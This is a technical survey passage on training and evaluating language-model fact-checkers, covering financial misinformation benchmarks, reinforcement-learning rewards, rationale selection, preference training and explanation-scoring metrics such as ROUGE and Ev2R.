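Liu and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the instruction data. They compared the tuned models with untuned models and with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, which they trained separately on each source to output a label.

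| System | Fin-Fact accuracy | Fin-Fact ROUGE-1 | FinGuard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, tuned | 68.2% | none | 99.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, untuned | 32.0% | 0.16 | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 64.5% | 0.21 | 56.0% |
| ChatGPT, untuned | 72.7% | 0.26 | 68.0% |
| FMDLlama from Llama 2 | 69.9% | 0.24 | 94.3% |
| FMDLlama from Llama 3.1 | 73.6% | 0.45 | 99.5% |

ROUGE-1 measures how many words an explanation shares with the reference explanation.

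### What the FinGuard gap can show

RoBERTa was wrong on about six of 1,500 articles, and ChatGPT on about 480. Both saw only the text of the articles and had no evidence to check it against, so better checking can't explain the gap of nearly 32 points. A human expert couldn't reach RoBERTa's 99.6% from the text alone, since some false reports about markets are plausible.

The fake and real articles probably differ in some way that is visible in the text but has little to do with accuracy. They might come from different outlets, cover different subjects or be formatted differently, but the scores don't show which. RoBERTa had 2,900 examples from which to learn the difference, and ChatGPT had none. So the result shows that FinGuard's two classes are easy to tell apart after training, but it is almost no evidence of which system would do better on a new false report.

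Some of the other untuned scores are too low to reflect misjudgement alone. Llama 2 7B got 31% on a task with two equally common answers, where guessing would get about 50%, so it probably gave many answers that the scoring program couldn't use. Its score on Fin-Fact supports this. Abburi and colleagues prompted the same model with their own instruction and got 65.3% on 196 Fin-Fact claims, against 32.0% in FMD-B. The claims were different, but chance in a sample of 196 would account for only about seven points either way. A large part of a tuned model's improvement over an untuned one can therefore come from answering in the right format.

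### What the Fin-Fact gaps can show

On Fin-Fact, the best FMDLlama leads ChatGPT by 0.9 points, or about 12 of 1,304 claims, which is well within the range of chance. But tuning improved Llama 3.1 8B by nine points, so it helped the small model catch up with a larger one.

The ROUGE-1 gap, 0.45 to 0.26, is much larger, and interpreting it requires knowing where the reference explanations come from. In *Deloitte (Drocks) at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, Abburi, Chandler and colleagues (2025) report that the context in the input is Fin-Fact's "Justification" field and the reference explanation is its "Evidence" field. Rangapur and colleagues took both fields from the fact-checking sites. They do not state that the two fields of an entry come from the same article, but their examples suggest it.

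One example is the claim that a video shows George Soros going bankrupt. The Justification begins with the fact-checker's finding, "We found no news reports that he's heading into bankruptcy". The Evidence includes a sentence about Meta flagging the post in its effort to combat false news. Rangapur and colleagues used BART, a summarisation model, to write an explanation from the Justification, and the explanation contains the same sentence about Meta. BART mostly condenses or copies its input, so that sentence was probably in the Justification too.

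The FMDLlama input also includes the claim summary, which can contain the finding too. For the question of whether Joe Biden called for an end to shareholder capitalism, the summary states that Facebook memes misrepresented his position, and the label is "false".

If the context and the reference share passages, a model can get a high ROUGE score by learning which parts to copy. Rangapur and colleagues' results fit this, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.81 for BART, far above the 0.45 in FMD-B, though the two papers may calculate ROUGE differently. ChatGPT had no examples of the expected response and presumably explained its verdicts in its own words, which ROUGE penalises even when the explanation is sound. The gap between ChatGPT and the tuned model therefore shows that tuning taught the model to sound like the reference texts, but ROUGE doesn't measure whether its reasons are better.

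The issue affected a competition. The Financial Misinformation Detection challenge, held with a workshop in January 2025, gave entrants the same 1,953 training and validation claims and the same 1,304 test claims, which the organisers split into a public and a private part. They ranked entries by the average of micro-F1, which equals accuracy here, and ROUGE-1. Abburi and colleagues came fourth by tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 918 claims, 306 with each label. On the private part they report:

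| System | Micro-F1 | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, untuned | 0.701 | 0.261 | 0.099 | 0.481 |
| FMDLlama | 0.718 | 0.450 | 0.346 | 0.584 |
| GPT-4o-mini, tuned | 0.788 | 0.743 | 0.698 | 0.765 |

Verdicts account for about 15% of the tuned model's lead over ChatGPT (0.087 / 2 = 0.044 out of 0.284), and word overlap accounts for the rest. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of consecutive words that an explanation shares with the reference. The model's score of 0.698 is very high for a freshly written explanation and suggests that it reproduced long stretches of the reference, which is feasible if they were in its input. On the public part, ChatGPT's and FMDLlama's verdicts scored about the same, at 0.763 and 0.761.

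Later work on finance also uses synthetic data. *FISCAL* generates pairs of financial claims and documents and trains a MiniCheck model on them to verify numerical claims. The model rivalled GPT-4o on Fin-Fact, though it is about a tenth of the size or smaller.

### Rewarding answers instead of supplying them

In all the methods so far, the developer supplies the complete response that the model should imitate. Since 2025, several groups have added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and a program scores them. Most of them use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each claim, the model writes several responses, and each gets a reward R. The training signal is the difference between a response's reward and the group's average:

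A_i = R_i − (1/k) Σ R_j

where k is the number of responses. Training makes responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose a model writes five responses, and a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If three are correct, the average is 0.6, so each correct response gets +0.4 and each wrong one −0.6. If all five are correct, or all five wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the claim.

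The data for this stage needs only claims, documents and labels, not written explanations, but wrong labels can do more damage. If a label is wrong and four of five responses give the correct verdict, the average reward is 0.2. Relative to that average, the response that matches the wrong label gets +0.8 and each correct response gets −0.2.

*ThinknCheck* (2026), a small verifier that writes its reasoning before its verdict, shows how simple a reward can be:

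R = 0.5 × R_format + R_accuracy

R_format is +1 if the response has separate marked sections for the reasoning and the solution, and −1 otherwise. R_accuracy depends on whether the verdict is right, with a weight of 0.6356 for supported claims and 2.3435 for unsupported ones, so a correct "no" counts about 3.7 times as much as a correct "yes". These weights equal the inverse-frequency weights for the two labels if 79% of the training claims are supported, and they prevent the model from getting most of the reward by always answering "yes".

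Neither term of the reward depends on what the reasoning contains, so a response with irrelevant reasoning in the right place and a correct verdict earns the full reward. The reasoning can still improve if it helps the model reach correct verdicts, but the reward does not otherwise encourage sound reasoning.

Other recent systems reward more than the verdict. *From Verdict to Process* (2026) divides verification into asking questions about the claim, searching for answers and giving a verdict, and it rewards all three stages. *DeLIVeR* (2026) applies GRPO only to the questions. It compares several sets of questions for the same claim, uses each set to collect evidence from a knowledge graph (a database of facts stored as links between things), and rewards the sets for format, structure and accuracy. *Veri-R1* also trains its verifier with reinforcement learning.

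Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, train a model to split sentences into smaller claims for a separate verifier to check. They first instruction-tune it on 13,700 examples written by Llama 3.1 405B, because a model that can't yet produce the right format would rarely earn a reward. They then train it with GRPO on about 2,300 sentences with factuality labels. The reward is the sum of three scores between 0 and 1: one for format, one for the verifier's result, and one from an LLM judge that checks each smaller claim against a list of criteria, such as whether it adds anything not in the original sentence.

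They tested two ways of scoring the verifier's result. Suppose a sentence is labelled supported, the model splits it into two claims, and the verifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. The stricter method, with a pass mark of 0.5, fails the second claim, so it counts the whole sentence as unsupported and gives a score of 0. The other method takes the geometric mean of the probabilities, √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, and gives a score of 1 − (0.6 − 1)² = 0.84, so the model gets partial credit for coming close.

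The trained eight-billion-parameter model raised the verifier's macro-F1 to 71.75, averaged over six test settings, 2.6 points more than the same model with prompting alone. But the verifier that supplies the reward is Bespoke Labs' MiniCheck, and Llama 3.1 405B generated both MiniCheck's synthetic training data and the 13,700 starting examples. If MiniCheck has learned a bias from Llama's data, the reward will favour claims phrased to suit that bias, at least when the resulting verdicts still match the labels.

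Reinforcement learning is used alongside the earlier methods. *ThinknCheck* also starts from a model that has had ordinary instruction tuning, and it adds its own kind of synthetic data by having a model rewrite each arithmetic problem as a document with one claim that follows from it and one that doesn't. The written responses now mainly teach the format and a basic level of skill, and reinforcement learning uses the labels to improve that skill.

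## What are models trained to write as an explanation?

Before any reinforcement learning, most verifiers learn to explain their verdicts by imitating written explanations. The datasets differ in who wrote these explanations and what information the writers had.

| Explanation target | Example | What the writer had seen |
|---|---|---|
| A fact-checker's own text | PUBHEALTH | Everything the investigation turned up |
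| An annotator's short justification | AVeriTeC | The claim, with questions and answers about it |
| A teacher model's rationale | LonsRex | The claim alone |

PUBHEALTH (Kotonya and Toni, 2020) pairs about 11,800 health claims with explanations written by journalists. These explanations may include facts the journalist gathered, such as a hospital's denial of a story. A model trained to write them from the claim alone lacks that information, so it may learn to make up denials. If the input includes the journalist's article, the model can copy from it, as probably happened with Fin-Fact.

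AVeriTeC's justifications avoid both problems, because a model given the same input as the annotators has all the information it needs to write them. But people had to write each justification, so the dataset is small.

A teacher model can write hundreds of thousands of rationales, too many for people to read, so developers usually keep only those whose verdict matches the claim's label. Wang and colleagues built LonsRex because they found this check too weak.

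### How LonsRex selects rationales

1. Wang and colleagues collected about 316,000 claims labelled real or fake from public repositories. They treated two claims as duplicates if the first 100 tokens matched.
2. Three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 32, 80 and 235 billion parameters, each wrote a rationale and a verdict for every claim, which gave about 948,000 rationales.
3. A filter removed rationales with the wrong verdict, and also those that were too long, repetitive, garbled or in the wrong format. About 598,000 were left.
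4. A scoring method picked the best 200,000, and three small models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters learned from these.

Step 3 kept only 63% of the rationales. Random guessing would give the right verdict half the time, so some of the kept rationales were probably right by luck.

The scoring in step 4 estimates how much each step of a rationale contributes to the verdict. It deletes the step and measures how the probability of the verdict changes:

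Δ_l = log P_θ(ŷ | x, E) − log P_θ(ŷ | x, E without step l)

Here x is the claim, E the full rationale, ŷ the verdict, and P_θ the probability that an existing language model gives that verdict. Suppose the claim is that Jack Nicklaus won the Masters five times, the verdict is "fake", and the model assigns "fake" a probability of 0.90 after reading the whole rationale. The probabilities in this example are invented.

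| Step in the rationale | Probability of "fake" without it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nicklaus won in 1963, 1965, 1966, 1972, 1975 and 1986 | 0.45 | ln(0.90 / 0.45) = +0.69 |
| The claim names no source | 0.88 | ln(0.90 / 0.88) = +0.02 |
| Nicklaus was one of the best golfers of his time | 0.94 | ln(0.90 / 0.94) = −0.04 |

The last step is true and relevant, but it makes the claim more believable and so counts against the verdict. Any rationale that weighs both sides will contain steps with negative contributions.

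Wang and colleagues found that on average 42.85% of the steps in rationales with correct verdicts had a negative contribution, and they call such steps unnecessary. This share is not especially high, because most contributions were close to zero, and about half would be negative if the steps had no effect beyond small random changes. The share was almost the same in rationales with wrong verdicts (41.55%), so it does little to separate good rationales from bad ones.

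They also asked how many steps a rationale needs. They ranked its steps by contribution, kept only the top κ, and called these sufficient if

log P_θ(ŷ | x, top κ steps) ≥ (1 − 0.01) × log P_θ(ŷ | x, E)

Two steps were sufficient in only about 2.8% of the rationales with correct verdicts, and up to four steps in about 12.9%. But the test is extremely strict. It multiplies the log probability that the whole rationale gives the verdict by 0.99, and because that logarithm is negative, this raises the threshold. If the whole rationale gives the verdict a probability of 0.900, the selected steps alone have to reach 0.901. Even if the factor should have been 1.01, the threshold would be 0.899. Two steps that brought the probability to 0.89 would fail either way, though most people would call them sufficient.

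### What the selection score favours

The score used to pick the final 200,000 rationales is the average of two parts. One part multiplies the average contribution of a rationale's steps by the share of steps whose contribution is not negative, and then by 1 − s, where s is the log-probability of the verdict given only the three best steps minus its log-probability given all of them. For the Nicklaus rationale, the first two factors give 0.224 × 2/3, or about 0.15.

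This last factor lowers the score of a rationale whose three best steps make a strong case by themselves. Wang and colleagues intend it to discourage padding. But they also write that a good rationale should contain a compact set of steps that can support the verdict on its own, and the formula works against that aim.

The other part compares the three teachers' rationales for the same claim. A program groups their steps into "perspectives", such as checking the source or judging scientific plausibility. The importance of a perspective v is

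φ(v) = −(1/K) Σ log(1 + e^(−Δ))

where K is the number of rationales for the claim and the sum runs over those that contain v. Here Δ is the change in log-probability when all the steps belonging to v are removed. A rationale's score is the sum over its perspectives. Wang and colleagues say that a rationale should score higher if it contains more of the perspectives that contribute a lot. But every φ(v) is negative, so each additional perspective lowers the score, and a perspective that all three teachers used lowers it more than an equally useful one that only one teacher used.

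If the program follows the published formula, it favours short rationales with few perspectives. This preference may partly explain why the method works. The tuned four-billion-parameter model, LonsRex-4B, writes 677 tokens per claim on average, while the untuned model wrote 1,155 when told to reason step by step. Training on the 200,000 shortest rationales with correct verdicts would show how much the more complicated score adds.

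### Why some reasoning models lean towards "fake"

Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained to reason at length often labeled genuine articles fake, a problem they call over-verification. A model that writes more checks has more chances to find something suspicious, and one suspicious detail is often enough for a "fake" verdict. If each check independently had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a true article, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 23% with five checks and 54% with fifteen.

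PolitiFact++, one of their test sets, has 194 real articles and 97 fake ones. With a step-by-step prompt, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b recognised about 86% of the fake articles but only 43% of the real ones. Llama 3.1 70B, which is not a reasoning model, recognised 62% of the fake articles and 93% of the real ones. These percentages are calculated from each model's reported accuracy and F1 scores.

Wang and colleagues' own results include an exception to their conclusion that stronger models, especially reasoning models, always have this problem. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, recognised about 71% of the fake articles and 98% of the real ones. The prompt also matters. On another test set, MultiDis, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy rose from 66% to 85% when the prompt first asked which persuasion techniques an article used. The models compared also differ in much more than the length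 of their reasoning, so the comparison cannot show that extra checks cause the lean.

A small model can pick up the bias from its teacher. Qwen3-4B scored 56.8% on PolitiFact++ after training on 180,000 rationales from gpt-oss-120b, all with correct verdicts, and 83.4% after training on about as many from Qwen3-32B.

### What the tuned models gained

Wang and colleagues tested the models on four existing datasets, chosen because they were recent. MultiDis and EUDisinfo contain only articles published after January 2024. GossipCop++ and PolitiFact++ date from 2023, and the researchers left out the machine-written articles in them. They don't report checking whether any test articles were in the training data, so some of the older ones may appear in both. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its first row is calculated from the number of real and fake articles in each dataset.

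| System | GossipCop++ (1,000) | PolitiFact++ (291) | MultiDis (499) | EUDisinfo (359) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "real" | 50.0 | 66.7 | 73.9 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, direct question | 58.9 | 78.0 | 73.0 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, step-by-step prompt | 57.6 | 71.4 | 58.9 | 63.9 |
| Tuned on 316,000 labels without rationales | 50.5 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 65.1 |
| Tuned on all 598,000 rationales | 63.9 | 77.6 | 84.1 | 77.7 |
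| LonsRex-4B (200,000 rationales) | 68.0 | 87.1 | 92.3 | 85.0 |

The headline improvement of 22.97% is in percentage points, averaged over the three small models, and it combines accuracy with F1. The baseline is the step-by-step prompt, which made Qwen3-4B worse. Qwen3-4B's average gain is 19.8 points over that prompt, 15.8 over the direct question and 12.1 over the best prompt tested, which is still a large improvement.

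On every test set, models trained on the selected 200,000 rationales scored higher than models trained on all 598,000, by four to ten points for the four-billion-parameter model and by two to seven for the smallest. This is good evidence that selection helps. The experiments don't include training on a random sample of 200,000 rationales from the three teachers, which would separate the effect of selecting by score from the effect of using a smaller dataset.

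The model tuned on labels alone did very badly, and on PolitiFact++ it did worse than always answering "real" would have. Wang and colleagues take this as proof that a model needs rationales to learn the task. But the label-only model trained on every claim, while the others trained only on claims for which a teacher had reached the labelled verdict. That filter probably removed many claims that were wrongly labelled or impossible to decide from the text. Training the label-only model on the same filtered claims would have been a fairer comparison.

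### Influence on the verdict is not truth

The teachers in LonsRex wrote their verification steps from the claim alone. Thibault and colleagues found in their audit that many claims cannot be settled that way. A teacher without evidence can still write confident steps, and if its verdict happens to match the label, the rationale can enter the training data.

The contribution score doesn't catch this, because it measures only how strongly a step moves a model towards its answer. Suppose the first step about Nicklaus stated that he won the Masters twice, in 1963 and 1975. This is false, but it contradicts "five times" just as clearly as the true list does, so the step could get the same contribution of +0.69. The verdict would still be correct, and the rationale would pass every filter.

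The coral article put the wrong dates on the statistics, but LonsRex-4B's rationale for it contains a line headed "Fact Check" and concludes that the article matches verified reports from scientific bodies. The model had consulted no reports. Its training taught it to write in the form of a fact-check without searching for evidence. Wang and colleagues report that an LLM judge rated the tuned models' rationales about as highly as those of much larger models, but the judge was Qwen3-235B, one of the three teachers.

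The small models' scores also suggest that the test doesn't depend much on knowledge. DeepSeek-V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, should store far more information about current events than the smallest tuned model, with 1.5 billion. But with a step-by-step prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 89.1% on MultiDis and 78.9% on EUDisinfo, below the small model's 90.6% and 83.2%. The small model may have learned what genuine and fake articles tend to look like, but then it is unclear why training on labels alone didn't teach it the same thing.

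### Pairs of good and bad explanations

Lu and Liu (2024), in *Mining the Explainability and Generalization*, tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on explanations that the model had written itself. The task is grounded, so the model always has evidence. It answers yes or no to whether the evidence contradicts the claim and explains why.

Llama 2 wavered between "yes" and "no" when it met the same claim several times, but it usually explained the right answer sensibly once it was given the label. It was therefore given the label for each claim and wrote up to ten explanations for "yes" and ten for "no". Each training pair contains the right answer and the wrong answer, each with one of its explanations. This produced 148,232 pairs from FEVEROUS, a dataset of Wikipedia claims, and 221,373 from HoVer. Some pairs came from copies of the original examples in which a program had changed a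 name or other detail. If the evidence contradicted the altered claim, the prompt could also include the change as a hint. Claims that Llama 2 had often judged correctly without the label supplied more pairs.

In preference training, the model learns to make the good response more probable relative to the bad one. The usual method, called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), minimises

L = −log σ(β [log(π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − log(π_θ(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x))])

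where y_c is the good response, y_r the bad one, π_ref the original model, π_θ the model in training and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Lu and Liu set β to 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If the good response then becomes half as likely and the bad one a hundredth as likely, the loss falls to 0.52, even though the model has become less likely to write the good response. Lu and Liu therefore added two constraints, which push the good response to at least 1.1 times its original probability and the bad one to at most 0.9 times.

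| System (macro-F1) | FEVEROUS | HoVer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with ten examples in the prompt | 63.6 | 53.4 |
| Ordinary tuning instead of preference training | 92.2 | 57.5 |
| Ordinary DPO | 94.0 | 80.3 |
| DPO with the two constraints | 94.4 | 81.3 |
| The same, without explanations | 94.5 | 82.6 |
| RoBERTa-NLI, a small classifier | 91.6 | 84.4 |

Training with the bad responses greatly improved accuracy on HoVer. The two responses in each pair differ in both answer and explanation, but the model did slightly better when it trained on the answers alone. So the improvement came from learning which answer was right, and the explanations did not measurably improve accuracy. Training on explanations did preserve the model's ability to explain its answers. Without that training, its explanations tended to be repetitive and irrelevant.

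ClearCheck, another grounded verifier, also did about equally well with and without written reasoning, while LonsRex depended on its rationales. This may be because a grounded model can compare the claim with a document in its input, while a model that has only the claim may need to write down what it remembers before using it.

Lu and Liu report that Llama 2 wrote a reasonable explanation only 56% of the time for HoVer claims that need three or four articles, even when it had the right label. The supposedly good response in a pair can therefore contain bad reasoning, and they rely on repeated sampling to make up for this.

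Even their example of a good explanation is flawed. The claim is that the politician Jay Inslee won 55.85% of the vote in a 2010 primary, and the evidence gives 57.67% as his share in an election that year. Llama 2 was told that the evidence contradicts the claim, and it gave a "year difference" as the reason, although both elections took place in 2010. The claim is about a primary and the evidence is about a general election, so the two results don't contradict each other.

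The tuned model still invented contradictions. One claim describes an Arctic convoy of the Second World War as tropical. The model identified this error, but also listed the convoy's 19 merchant ships and its escorts as inconsistent with an Arctic convoy, which nothing in the evidence suggests. Training the model to justify the answer "yes, it contradicts" may have taught it to list as many contradictions as possible.

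### Arguing both sides before the verdict

In the designs above, the same model gives the verdict and writes the explanation. *Entailed Opinion Matters* (Kumar, Garg and colleagues, 2025) divides these two tasks between models.

1. A language model sorts each sentence of evidence into supporting or refuting the claim.
2. The same model writes a justification of up to 150 words for "true" from the supporting sentences, and another for "false" from the refuting ones. If a group is empty, it writes from its own knowledge.
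3. A smaller model, RoBERTa or XLNet, reads the claim with both justifications and learns to output the verdict.

They used LIAR-RAW, which adds evidence to PolitiFact statements that each have one of six ratings, and RAWFC, a set of Snopes claims that Cheung and Lam used to test FactLLaMA. The table gives macro-F1 with Llama 3.1 8B as the writer. The smaller model is XLNet for LIAR-RAW and RoBERTa for RAWFC.

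| What the verdict rests on | LIAR-RAW | RAWFC |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Claim and a neutral summary of the evidence | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Claim and refuting justification | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Claim and supporting justification | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Claim and both justifications | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Both justifications, with Llama prompted for the verdict | 0.13 | 0.35 |

The best earlier systems that Kumar and colleagues list scored 0.42 and 0.61, so the improvement is very large. A supporting justification always argues that the claim is true, whatever the correct verdict, yet RoBERTa reached 0.80 on RAWFC with only that argument. The way the argument is written must therefore reveal a lot about the correct verdict.

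An innocent explanation is that a language model argues less convincingly for a claim it judges false, and a classifier can learn to detect this. For example, Llama refused to write a supporting justification for the claim that Florida Democrats had "voted to impose Sharia law on women", and the classifier can learn to associate refusals with the label "pants on fire". This would be a legitimate signal, although it reflects the language model's judgment of the claim more than the evidence.

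The other explanation is that the model writing the justifications had access to the correct rating. The prompt that sorts the evidence includes a line reading "Label for Claim", followed by a slot. If that slot held the fact-checker's rating for the test claims too, the sorting would depend on the answer. For a claim rated true, the model might classify nearly every sentence as supporting, leaving almost nothing for the refuting justification. The justification prompts always give "True" for one justification and "False" for the other, so those labels don't reveal the rating. But the prompts also tell the model not to mention "the label 'label'", and the second "label" may also be a slot.

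Kumar and colleagues don't report what they put in the prompt's label slot for test claims. Several of their results would be consistent with a label leak. The same writer produced neutral summaries from the same evidence using a prompt without a label slot, and RoBERTa scored only 0.49 with them. On LIAR-RAW claims that had no evidence, the full method scored 0.48, while Llama scored 0.20 when prompted with the claims and their evidence. Without evidence to sort, the justifications for those claims came from the writer's memory or from a label in the later prompts.

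Not all the results suggest a leak. RoBERTa scored only 0.49 on RAWFC with justifications by Google's Gemma 7B, and a visible label should have helped Gemma too, unless the model made little use of it. Repeating the test with the label slot empty would show whether the label leaked. It would also match real use, since a claim that still needs checking has no label.

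## How are explanations and evidence scored?

A verdict is correct if it matches the benchmark's label, but explanations are harder to score because two good explanations of the same verdict may share hardly any words. Most scoring methods compare a system's explanation or evidence with a reference that a person wrote. Early methods compared the words, and recent ones ask a language model to compare the content.

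### Comparing words

ROUGE, the word-overlap measure used to score FMDLlama's explanations, was first used to score summaries. ROUGE-1 precision is the number of shared words divided by the length of the generated text, and recall is the same number divided by the length of the reference. Researchers usually report the F1 of the two. ROUGE-2 is calculated the same way with pairs of neighbouring words.

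Suppose the claim is that Jack Nicklaus won the Masters five times. The reference explanation is "The claim is false because Nicklaus won the Masters six times, not five", which has 13 words.

| Explanation | Words | Shared words | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true because Nicklaus won the Masters five times, not six. | 13 | 12 | 2 × 12 / (13 + 13) = 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Nicklaus owns six green jackets, so the figure is one too low. | 12 | 4 | 2 × 4 / (12 + 13) = 0.32 | 0 |

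The first explanation is wrong and scores almost three times as high as the second, which is right.

BERTScore compares meanings instead of spellings. A language model turns each word or word piece into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. Each vector in the explanation (c) is then matched with the most similar one in the reference (r):

precision = (1/|c|) Σ_i max_j cos(c_i, r_j)

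Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. Recall is computed the same way, except that it matches each token in the reference to its most similar token in the explanation. BERTScore would give the second explanation some credit for using "owns" where the reference has "won". But the first explanation would still score very high, because only one of its words is not in the reference, and "true" and "false" tend to have similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts.

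### AVeriTeC's evidence score

In AVeriTeC, a correct verdict earns nothing unless the questions and answers that the system returns as evidence are good enough. Because a system can find the same fact on many web pages, exact matching would be too strict, so the score allows approximate matches:

u = (1/|Y|) max Σ_ŷ Σ_y f(ŷ, y) X(ŷ, y)

Y is the set of reference items, y is one of them, and ŷ is an item that the system returned. X is 1 if ŷ and y are paired and 0 otherwise, and each item can belong to at most one pair. The similarity f is METEOR, a word-overlap measure that also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairs with the largest total similarity. Only the first ten returned items count, and the verdict counts only if u is at least 0.25.

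In this example, the mayor claims that a bus lane cut journey times by 20%. Reference item A reports a 20% improvement at rush hour, and item B reports a 4% improvement over the whole day. The similarities below are invented.

| Returned item | Similarity to A | Similarity to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How much did journey times fall? By 20% at rush hour and 4% over the day. | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2. Did rush-hour journeys get faster? Yes, by 20%. | 0.40 | 0.10 |
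| 3. When did the lane open? In March. | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The algorithm pairs item 1 with B and item 2 with A, so u = (0.44 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.42, and the verdict counts. Pairing item 1 with A, its closest match, would leave only 0.10 for item 2 and B, and u would be (0.48 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.29. Item 3 stays unpaired, which does not lower u.

A system that returned only item 1 would have u = 0.48 / 2 = 0.24, and its verdict would not count, although item 1 contains both facts. If it returned item 1 twice, u would be (0.48 + 0.44) / 2 = 0.46. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, describe a competition among 21 teams, several of which noticed that repeating a question could raise their score. The organisers tested this by adding two copies of each question to their baseline system, which raised its evidence score by 2 points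 and its overall score by 0.5 points. The four best teams returned 9 to 12 items per claim on average, compared with three for the baseline.

The threshold is also hard to interpret. When a second group of annotators gathered evidence for 100 AVeriTeC claims, their questions and answers scored on average only 0.22 against the first group's, below the threshold. Often the two groups had approached the claim differently. To compare alcohol consumption in South Africa with that in other countries, one annotator found that South Africa ranked ninth of 53 African countries, and another found its average consumption per person, 7.1 litres. Both answers are useful evidence, but they share few words.

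Wrong evidence can also score well. One claim in the competition was that a newly qualified teacher in the UK earned £21,500 in 2010 and £22,000 in 2018, but the reference evidence gives £21,588 and £23,720. One system returned the claim's own figures as its answers and got a high score because its questions and answers were worded like those in the reference evidence.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues had members of the competing teams rate 278 samples of evidence from 1 to 5. The correlation between these ratings and the evidence score was 0.005 for coverage (how much of the reference the evidence contains) and 0.008 for relevance to the claim. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score and the ratings put the samples in the same order, and 0 means no relation. The raters could also be wrong, as when one gave the teacher example full marks for coverage even though the salaries differed.

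### From word overlap to an LLM judge

The second competition replaced METEOR with Ev2R, an LLM judge. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, give two reasons: the old score's near-zero correlation with human ratings, and its habit of penalising valid evidence that differs from the reference. The judge splits the reference evidence into separate facts and checks whether the returned evidence supports each one:

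recall = reference facts that the returned evidence supports / all reference facts

The judge may use only the two texts, not background knowledge. A verdict counts if recall is above 0.5. Evidence that repeats the wrong teacher salaries should now fail. Item 1 in the bus example should score 1 on its own because it states both facts.

The results on numerical claims suggest that the judge is stricter about wrong figures. In 2024, the competing systems averaged 0.29 both on numerical claims and on claims about events and properties. In 2025, the average was 0.16 on numerical claims and 0.30 on the others. The organisers think the new measure probably contributed to this gap.

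In *Ev2R*, Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024) had tested the judge on the ratings from the first competition, which all three helped to organise. The full Ev2R score has two halves. One is the F1 of recall and precision, where precision is the share of returned facts that the reference supports. The other is the probability that a small classifier, DeBERTa, gives the correct verdict after reading the claim and the returned evidence. The table shows the rank correlations with the human ratings.

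| Scorer | Coverage | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (longest shared word sequence) | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| METEOR on the whole evidence text | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| METEOR with Hungarian pairing | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Classifier alone | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Ev2R with GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Ev2R with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.28 |

Ev2R is clearly better than word overlap on relevance. On coverage, its correlation is about 0.1 higher than plain METEOR's, but each correlation is based on 278 ratings and has a margin of error of about 0.11. METEOR did much better without the pairing step, so pairing may have caused much of the old score's failure. The classifier, which doesn't use the reference evidence, did about as well as the full method.

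Tests with altered evidence give stronger support for the judge. When Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos added a redundant sentence, which should not affect the score, METEOR fell by 26% and the judge's recall by 0.1%. When they removed a significant part of the evidence, METEOR fell by 31% and the judge's recall by 60%. Random shuffling, which they also count as a change of meaning, lowered the judge's recall by only 6%.

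The competitions use only Ev2R's recall, so they do not solve the problem of alternative evidence. A judge that follows its instructions will find that "7.1 litres per person" does not support "ninth of 53 countries", so recall on that fact will be zero. Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos added the classifier partly for such cases, because it can recognise that alternative evidence leads to the right verdict. In the second competition, human raters found 79% of the evidence samples mostly or very relevant to the claim, but gave 41% of them one of the two lowest marks for coverage. The judge's recall correlated with the ratings at 0.40 for coverage and 0.24 for relevance, much better than the first competition's score.

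In the 2026 competition on claims that combine text and images, an LLM judge also scores the written justifications. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, dropped ROUGE-1 because it is too inflexible for free text. They chose Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B as the judge so that others could reproduce the scores. They cite Ev2R's strong agreement with human raters, but the tests above found moderate correlations and covered evidence, so they don't show how well the judge rates justifications.

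The threshold also fell to 0.3. A system that finds one of three reference facts has a recall of 0.33, which passes in 2026 but would have failed in 2025. The claims changed as well, and the 2025 systems had to run on a single graphics card, so the winning scores of 63% in 2024, 33% in 2025 and 55% in 2026 can't show whether systems improved.

### Valid reasons behind verdicts marked wrong

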